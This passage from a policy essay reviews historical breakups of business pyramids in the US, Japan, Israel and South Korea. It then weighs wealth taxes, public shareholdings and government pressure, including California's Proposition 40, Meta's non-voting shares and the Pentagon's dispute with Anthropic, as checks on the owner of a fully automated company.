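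Lawsuits delayed enforcement of the Act until 1940 and continued until 1946. The groups' share of non-financial corporate assets was still 45% in 1940 but had fallen to 9% by 1950 (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020, *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*).

The Act can't explain most of that fall. Only about one group in five was mainly in utilities, and of the 900 companies that left their groups between 1937 and 1950, just 149 were on the regulator's list for restructuring under the Act. Kandel and colleagues think that several reforms, including the dividend tax and stronger protection for investors, worked together during a long period of political hostility to big business. They found no evidence that ordinary antitrust suits played a direct part. Because the reforms overlapped, their data can't show how much each contributed.

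Large pyramids never came back, even after Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Founders who want a larger share of the votes than of the equity now use dual-class shares. A limit on layers of companies would not reduce Musk's control of SpaceX, because he holds his votes directly. The Act's one-industry rule is more relevant to an automated company. It limited which businesses a group could combine, whether or not outsiders owned shares in them. A similar law could stop one owner from combining mines, power stations and robot factories, even if she had no co-owners.

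### Japan's family holding companies

Before 1945, Japanese families controlled business groups called *zaibatsu*, each through a holding company at the top of a pyramid of companies. The groups held over a quarter of the country's capital assets and a much larger share of its heavy industry. The four largest had hundreds of subsidiaries, which traded with one another and shared managers.

The *zaibatsu* had helped industrialize Japan since the 1880s. During the Second World War, they armed and supplied the military and ran factories in Japanese-controlled Korea and northern China. The American occupation authorities partly blamed them for Japanese militarism, but Hamdani and colleagues point out that the wealth of the *zaibatsu* also created tension with army officers, many of whom came from poor rural families.

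The occupation authorities set up a commission that took the shares of the holding companies and the families. By one count, these shares represented more than 40% of all corporate assets in Japan. The commission sold most of them to employees and people who lived near the factories, often at low fixed prices. The authorities also removed the pre-war managers and banned holding companies, a ban that lasted fifty years. When the programme ended in 1950, individuals owned about 70% of all shares.

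This broad ownership lasted only a few years. The Americans had left the *zaibatsu* banks almost untouched, because by 1948 they were more worried about communism than about competition. Banks and companies, often from the same former *zaibatsu*, began to buy stakes in one another. If ten companies each buy 6% of each of the other nine, 54% of every company belongs to the other nine, although no single company controls another. These looser groups became known as *keiretsu*. By the mid-1950s, individuals' share of the stock market had fallen back to its pre-war level.

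Hamdani and colleagues give two possible explanations. Perhaps the reforms left managers with nobody to supervise them, and the banks took on that role. Or managers may have wanted friendly shareholders who would protect them from takeovers. The Americans failed to create a nation of small shareholders, but the families didn't regain control. The second result mattered more for limiting the use of companies for private ends, because a *keiretsu* manager who wanted to build a monument would presumably have had to persuade several bankers and other managers.

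### Israel's limit on layers

Israel's large groups were much newer. In the 1990s a few families borrowed heavily to buy state companies and older family businesses. By 2008, excluding companies also listed abroad, 34 groups controlled about three-quarters of the value of the Tel Aviv stock market. Some pyramids had five or more layers.

The families used the groups mainly to buy more companies, often in unrelated industries. Several also invested in newspapers and television channels, apparently to influence public opinion. Their companies grew no faster and earned no more than independent ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, some of the largest groups asked the government for a bailout, which it refused.

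The government appointed a committee on economic concentration in 2010. The next year, large protests broke out over the cost of living, including high prices in industries that the groups dominated. The committee had first proposed giving small shareholders more power, but its final report recommended limits on the groups themselves, and parliament adopted them in 2013. The law made three main changes:

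- A group could have no more than three layers of listed companies by 2017, and two by the end of 2019.
- A large group could own major financial companies or major non-financial ones, but not both.
- Officials had to consider concentration across the whole economy, and not just in one market, when they applied competition policy or sold state assets.

By 2019 the number of groups had fallen from 34 to 13, and their share of the market had fallen to about 30%. But the decline began before the law, and debt caused much of it. Banks became less willing to lend to the groups, partly because regulators had tightened the rules, and creditors took over several companies that couldn't repay.

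Hamdani and colleagues counted 37 listed companies that the law affected directly. In 21 cases, the group took the company off the stock market or merged it into another group company. The controller often bought out the small shareholders with his own money. The law didn't count wholly owned private companies as layers unless they had publicly traded debt, so the same family could keep running the business.

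Such buyouts protected small shareholders from tunnelling, but they also removed the people with a right to sue. An owner rich enough to buy every share could comply with a limit on layers by becoming the sole owner, and corporate law hardly restrains sole owners. Only the rule against combining financial and other businesses would still limit her.

### South Korea's partial reform

South Korean families control business groups known as *chaebol*, including Samsung and Hyundai. Kandel and colleagues put Samsung's revenues at about 14% of the country's GDP, though revenue overstates the group's contribution to output. With cheap state loans, the *chaebol* helped South Korea industrialize. In the 1990s they borrowed too much, and several collapsed in the financial crisis of 1997.

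The government then introduced reforms with the support of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending it money. The reforms required clearer accounts and more independent directors, and made it easier for shareholders to sue, but they were not meant to break up the groups. The groups' debts fell, but between 2001 and 2017 Samsung's assets grew by 570%, while the economy grew by about 170% before adjusting for inflation. Samsung thus became about two and a half times as large relative to the economy. Much of this growth came from the success of Samsung Electronics, which better treatment of shareholders would not have prevented.

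In July 2025 South Korea extended directors' duty of loyalty, previously owed only to the company, to include shareholders. A second law that summer required large listed companies to allow cumulative voting from September 2026, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. If a company is electing five directors, anyone with just over a sixth of the votes can be sure of choosing one. These changes may make it harder for a controlling family to benefit at other shareholders' expense, but they don't limit what it can own.

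### Why governments seldom break up owners

The economists Randall Morck, Daniel Wolfenzon and Bernard Yeung argue that family-controlled business groups persist through economic entrenchment, in which owners use their economic power to block changes that would reduce it. Early in a country's development, a group can help its companies find capital, managers and suppliers. Once the country has good banks and courts, independent companies can manage without a group. A controlling family may therefore lobby against better markets, and the resulting weaker economy helps keep the family in control.

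A pyramid also makes lobbying cheap for the controlling family, because the other shareholders pay most of the cost. A reform might save ten million people $100 each, or $1 billion in total, but none of them would have reason to spend more than $100 supporting it. Israel's business groups also had newspapers and television channels.

Groups can also last because they are good at what they do, as the growth of Samsung Electronics suggests, and not only because they are entrenched. Nor can entrenchment by itself explain why some governments acted. In most of these cases, the owners were already in trouble. Insull's group had failed, Japan had lost a war, and Israel's families couldn't repay their debts. Even in the Congo, the companies had nearly exhausted the wild rubber by 1905. An automated company with little debt and its own supplies might withstand a crisis that weakened everyone else.

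### What the successful reforms had in common

| Case | Outside power | Crisis | Main measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo | Britain, with American support | Scandal over atrocities | Annexation | Under 5 years from Casement's report |
| United States | None | Great Depression | Limits on utility groups, tax on dividends between companies | 15 years from the 1935 Act |
| Japan | American occupation | Defeat in war | Seizure and resale of shares | 5 years |
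| Israel | None | No severe national crisis, but heavily indebted groups | Limits on layers and on combining businesses | 9 years from the committee's appointment |
| South Korea | IMF | Financial crisis | Better accounts and shareholder rights | Groups larger two decades later |

South Korea had both a crisis and outside pressure but didn't end concentrated ownership, so these aren't enough by themselves. Israel succeeded without an outside power or a severe crisis. Every successful government used measures aimed at ownership itself. Hamdani and colleagues consider it essential to have such measures and to apply them consistently for years. But only a government already determined to act would pass them, so its determination may have mattered more than the choice of law.

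Britain may have kept out pyramids, chains of companies controlled through small stakes, with a takeover rule. Since 1968, anyone bidding for 30% or more of a listed company has had to bid for all of it, which makes this kind of control expensive. Kandel and colleagues note that ownership of British companies was already widely spread decades earlier, so the rule may be only part of the explanation.

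The successful governments also seem to have depended little on the owners they acted against. Belgium had lent Leopold money, the occupation authorities in Japan answered to Washington, and Israel could refuse to bail out its business groups. South Korea's government, by contrast, relied heavily on the *chaebol* for growth, and its conservative presidents were especially reluctant to confront them. Nobody has measured this dependence across the cases, but it is the condition automation would be most likely to change. A government that got most of its revenue, electricity or weapons from one company would be in a weaker position than South Korea's.

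Foreign governments might then be the only ones able to act. They were able to force Leopold to give up the Congo because he depended on their recognition. They would have less influence over a company that needed neither their recognition nor their trade, and might have none over one that also supplied their armies.

### Owners who needed workers

Five cases are far too few to show how often such reforms succeed, and four of them are well known partly because the owner lost control. Hamdani and colleagues call their conclusions from four countries "tentative conjectures". Many concentrated owners have survived, even in stable democracies. Sweden has been one for generations, yet when Kandel and colleagues wrote, the Wallenberg family's group typically made up about a third of the value of the country's stock market.

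All of these owners needed many workers, but no strike ended their control. This is mildly reassuring about automation, since publicity, foreign pressure and legislation don't require anyone to stop work. But Roosevelt and the Israeli reformers responded to voters, most of whom belonged to families that depended on work for their income. If governments listen to voters partly because the economy needs them, automation could make legislation a weaker check too.

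Workers also made it easier to replace an owner. When the Americans dismissed the *zaibatsu* managers, the factories still had employees who knew how to run them and could take orders from someone else. A government that seized an automated company would legally own the shares, but it would also need control of the AI systems. If those systems obeyed only the former owner, the government might have to choose between leaving her in charge and shutting down the supply of food and electricity.

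## Taxes, public shareholdings and government orders

A government can restrain a company's owner without seizing the company. It can tax her, hold shares in the company for the public, or order her to do something. These powers work even if she has no co-owners, but only if officials and voters want to use them, and she can spend money to change their minds.

### California's vote on taxing billionaires

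In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have made California the first American state to tax billionaires' assets as well as their income. Anyone worth more than $1 billion who had lived in the state on 1 January 2026 would have owed a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth. The tax would have covered shares, private businesses, art and intellectual property, but generally not real estate or pensions, according to the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. The early residence date was meant to stop people from moving to avoid the tax, though the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge in *Billionaire Tax Explained*.

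The health workers' union behind the measure expected the tax to raise about $100 billion, which it wanted to use to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. It argued that about 200 billionaires held $2 trillion and paid lower tax rates than working families. ITEP, a tax research institute, argues that California's billionaires pay the state a small fraction of their economic income. One reason is that a founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until she sells.

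Opponents included Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association and several construction unions. They said that a one-time payment wouldn't fix a lasting shortage of money, and that billionaires would leave, costing the state their future income tax. In the official arguments published by the California Secretary of State, they cited an estimate by Stanford economists that the tax would cost the state $25 billion. The state's Legislative Analyst, however, expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the losses would take more than 25 years to reach the opponents' figure.

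Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). They also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on owning shares, savings and other personal property. It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, 2026, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*). Its supporters said it would stop the state from taxing people's retirement savings a second time. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban, which also constrains Democratic leaders who wanted a differently written wealth tax (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

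### What the campaign money did

Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. If the tax would have cost billionaires $100 billion as a group, the spending had to raise the chance of defeat by only about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for them.

Their reasons for spending the money don't show whether it worked. A Berkeley poll in March found 52% of registered voters in favour of the tax, according to Scot Scoop's *Proposed billionaire tax divides California ahead of November vote*. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) reports that the rival measures forced the union to spend most of its money early, on collecting signatures, which left it little to answer advertisements claiming that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

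But the people who vote differ from those who are registered, and prominent Democrats spent months criticizing the tax. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the result as part of a long record of Californians rejecting or limiting taxes. The billionaires also lost one of their measures, Proposition 41, so their spending didn't always get them the result they wanted.

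Voters were more willing to tax high incomes than assets. Californians extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000 at the same election, and voters in Washington state kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Perhaps voters consider taxes on income fairer. But campaigns also spent far less on the Washington measure, so the comparison can't show whether fairness or campaign spending explains the difference.

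Research on earlier ballot measures suggests that campaign spending affects results. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at blocking measures than at passing new ones. In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser noted that supporters spend more when they expect to lose, which makes their money look less effective than it is. After allowing for this, they found that spending on either side had a substantial effect on Californian measures from 1976 to 2004. The $378 million therefore probably reduced the vote for Proposition 40, but it is unknown whether it swayed as many as 2.8% of voters, the share who would have had to switch sides to change the result.

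An owner with a $1 trillion fortune could spend $378 million a year on politics, which is less than 0.04% of her wealth. The Californians persuaded other billionaires to share the cost, but she wouldn't have to.

### Meta's new shares

Taxing an owner's wealth can reduce her control, because she may have to sell shares to pay. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's potential bill under Proposition 40 at $12 billion. His ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when he sells them. Meta calculated that selling enough to pay the tax could reduce his voting power from 60.6% to about 53%, still a majority.

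The Next Web's *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (2026) describes the negotiations that followed. In July Zuckerberg told Meta's lead independent director that the tax might force him to sell shares. His lawyers then asked for a pay package like those of other founders. At a board dinner on 9 September, he said he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale four days later and warned that employees would notice. A special committee of directors agreed terms with him on 14 September. The talks had been so difficult that the committee's members had discussed resigning.

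On 19 January 2027, every Meta shareholder is due to receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his immediately. Another 2.5% becomes available each quarter while he runs Meta, so he could sell all of them after eight years. In return, he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for eight years while he leads the company.

If he sells all these Class C shares and nothing else changes, his stake will fall from 13.4% to 6.7% and he will keep the same votes. He would then gain from a personal project even if it cost Meta up to 15 times what it was worth to him, up from about 7.5 times now. Bebchuk and Kastiel had warned that controllers would use non-voting shares in this way, and a lawsuit had stopped Meta's earlier attempt. This time, companies through which Zuckerberg holds his shares approved the change in writing with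 56.1% of the votes. Meta told the other shareholders in its *Schedule 14C* (2026) that there would be no meeting and they did not need to do anything.

Meta had other reasons for creating the shares. It can use them to pay employees and raise money without diluting anyone's votes. It needs the money because it expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital investment in 2026 and had stopped buying back its own shares (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). The tax may have mainly affected the plan's timing and terms. Meta kept the plan after the tax was defeated, so Zuckerberg gained a way to sell shares without losing votes and never had to pay the tax.

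### How far a tax can reach

Proposition 40 would have done little to limit an owner whose fortune was growing quickly. If her wealth grew by 40% a year, as in the earlier reinvestment example, a single 5% tax would set her back by about eight weeks. If everyone else's grew by 10% a year, keeping her share of total wealth from rising would take a yearly wealth tax of about 21% on her alone.

A lower yearly tax could still reduce an owner's control if she had to pay it in shares. At 5% a year, a sole owner would have less than half of her company after 14 years, but the tax need not slow the company's growth. She could keep control by paying in non-voting shares, unless the law prevented it.

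Income tax has a different weakness, because it mostly applies when somebody sells something or gets paid. Suppose the robot company makes machines worth $100 billion and uses all of them to build more factories. It has no sales and therefore no profit to tax that year. The monument on the Moon would be easier to tax, because the authorities can treat something a company builds for its owner's personal use as a dividend. A wealth tax would also cover the factories, but officials would have to estimate the value of a company whose shares never trade.

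Proposition 42 would probably also prevent California from introducing a new state tax on owning robots. The California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* defines personal property as everything people own except real estate, which would presumably include robots. Counties could keep collecting their existing tax on business equipment.

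### AI profits that leave the country

A foreign owner is harder to tax. Suppose a British company earns £100 million, has running costs of £75 million, and pays an American AI company £25 million to use its model. The payment counts as a business expense, so the British company reports no profit and owes no corporation tax.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled a country in this position, with 2,000 households, a government, companies that use robots and AI, and a foreign owner of the AI. He assumed the owner can charge well above cost, and set the excess at a quarter of the combined output of cognitive work and AI, or about 13% of national output. The table shows the results once automation is nearly complete.

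| Tax | Revenue from companies and AI, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None on AI or robots | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be in the country to work there. But anyone can make more robots, and competition leaves their owners with little lasting profit. Most of the lasting profit goes to the owner of the AI model, and a government can tax it only by taxing AI revenue or licence fees, not through a wealth tax on residents.

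The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the figures. Wossnig chose the size of the AI profits himself, and most leading AI developers were still losing money when he wrote. The simulated country doesn't trade in goods, so the foreign owner can do little with its profits except buy local assets, and so the simulation exaggerates foreign ownership. A 30% tax on licence fees is also higher than most tax treaties allow.

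Owners can also reduce their taxes by booking profits in a low-tax country. In a version of the model with several taxes, allowing the foreign owner to do this with some of its profits reduced tax revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Moving the computers abroad had almost no effect on revenue.

Competition could remove the problem without a tax. If Goldstein and Salib are right, freely available models might push prices down to cost. In the simulation, foreigners' share of the country's capital would then fall towards zero, leaving the government almost nothing to tax.

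A country whose residents own the AI is in a better position because an ordinary wealth tax can reach them. Many of the American owners live in California, where voters have just banned new state taxes of that kind, though Congress could still try to enact a federal one. But Wossnig's model divides domestic AI profits among households in proportion to their shareholdings, so it can't represent a single person who owns everything. It also measures only who receives money and leaves out who decides what the machines do.

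### Sharing the income or the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of supporting people once AI and robots can do all the work. It argues that the proposals differ mainly in how much control they give people over the machines that provide their income.

| Arrangement | What people receive | What control it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments from the government | They vote for lawmakers, who tax and regulate companies |
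| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services paid for by shares the state owns | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | They vote the shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, with a device to direct or shut them down | They can stop production directly |

Basic income is the best known of these measures, and Elon Musk supports it. It would help people without changing who controls any company. The usual objection is that once people have lost the power to strike, only law and custom would make the government keep paying. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. They point out that rich countries already support people who can't work, and that taxpayers have a reason to keep enforcing the rules on one another. If one rich person stops paying, the rest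 fund the courts and officials who pursue him. But this works only if no single taxpayer is richer and stronger than all the others.

A sovereign wealth fund keeps its claim on a company's profits even if the company moves abroad. It can also afford experts and cast its votes as a block. But owning shares doesn't guarantee influence. If a public fund bought 10% of SpaceX in ordinary shares, it would have only about 2% of the votes. A controlling shareholder could also reinvest all the profits and pay no dividend.

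If people hold the shares themselves, officials can't simply stop the payments or vote on their behalf. But scattered shareholders seldom vote, and some would sell. A government could forbid sales, which would protect people from poverty but also prevent them from using their wealth in an emergency.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons to provide people with capital rather than leave them to buy it with their basic income. First, people may save too little because they are used to a world in which they can work. Second, each person who owns capital helps protect others from a dominant owner, a benefit that individual buyers would ignore. Third, one large fund may invest more efficiently than millions of individuals.

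Kill switches would restore something like the power to strike, but they would also let a hacker, a foreign government or an angry minority cut off food and electricity. Trammell and Ho acknowledge this danger and use the idea mainly to illustrate how direct a form of control could be.

Growth would also make off switches less effective. If an owner doubled her stock of machines every year and put no switches in the new ones, the machines people could turn off would make up less than 1% of the total after seven years. A 10% shareholding, by contrast, stays at 10% however many factories the company builds, unless the company issues more shares to somebody else.

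### American steps towards public ownership

In August 2025, the US federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. The public could profit if the share price rose, but the government gave up much of the control a shareholder normally has.

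A federal law passed in July 2025 created something like universal basic capital on a very small scale. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money is invested in funds that track American shares. With about 3.6 million births a year, this costs about $3.6 billion annually, roughly what Meta spends on capital investment in ten days.

Other proposals are more ambitious. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, though the order didn't create one. In 2021, Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value, which would be distributed to all adults. A company would have transferred about 22% of its shares after ten years. The plan has not become law. It would do most to limit owners' control if the shares carried votes and people kept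 them.

A large public stake would also give officials influence over the company. A public fund with enough votes could stop the owner from building a private police force, but it could also make the company build surveillance systems for the government. Who appoints the fund's managers therefore matters as much as how many shares it holds.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also pressure a company without owning any of it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to require its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their systems. Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these restrictions, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

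On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The decision also affected contractors that used Claude in systems they provided to the Pentagon.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was a security risk.

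On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

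The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for choosing its own suppliers. Unlike an elected government, which answers to voters, an AI company's owner may answer to nobody, and a private veto over lawful military decisions is a form of power over public institutions. An army that depended on the robot company would have good reason to worry that the company's owner could change its systems remotely.

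But the restrictions Anthropic defended limited what the government could do, including to its own citizens. The Pentagon penalized the company for refusing to remove them. A government could use the same power against an owner who declined to supply robots for a secret police force. The conflicting rulings show that courts might restrain that power, but the removal order's 180 days ran out before the appeals court ruled.

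The dispute also shows that this kind of pressure has limits. Anthropic kept its restrictions when the deadline came and still sold shares to the public in November. An owner who sold nothing to the government or its contractors would have even less to lose from such a designation.

### Ordering a company to produce, or taking it over

Governments can do more than refuse to buy. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other customers. When steelworkers planned a strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do this without Congress, and he returned the mills.

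Congress can authorize the government to take over a company for public use, but the Constitution requires fair compensation. If the owner of the robot company received $1 trillion for it, she would no longer command its factories or its police robots, but she could still afford her monument on the Moon if others were willing to build it.

Government officials who took over the company would command the same machines. Dividing the company among several independent owners, as the occupation authorities tried to do with Japan's family-owned business groups after the Second World War, would avoid giving all of that power to one government department.
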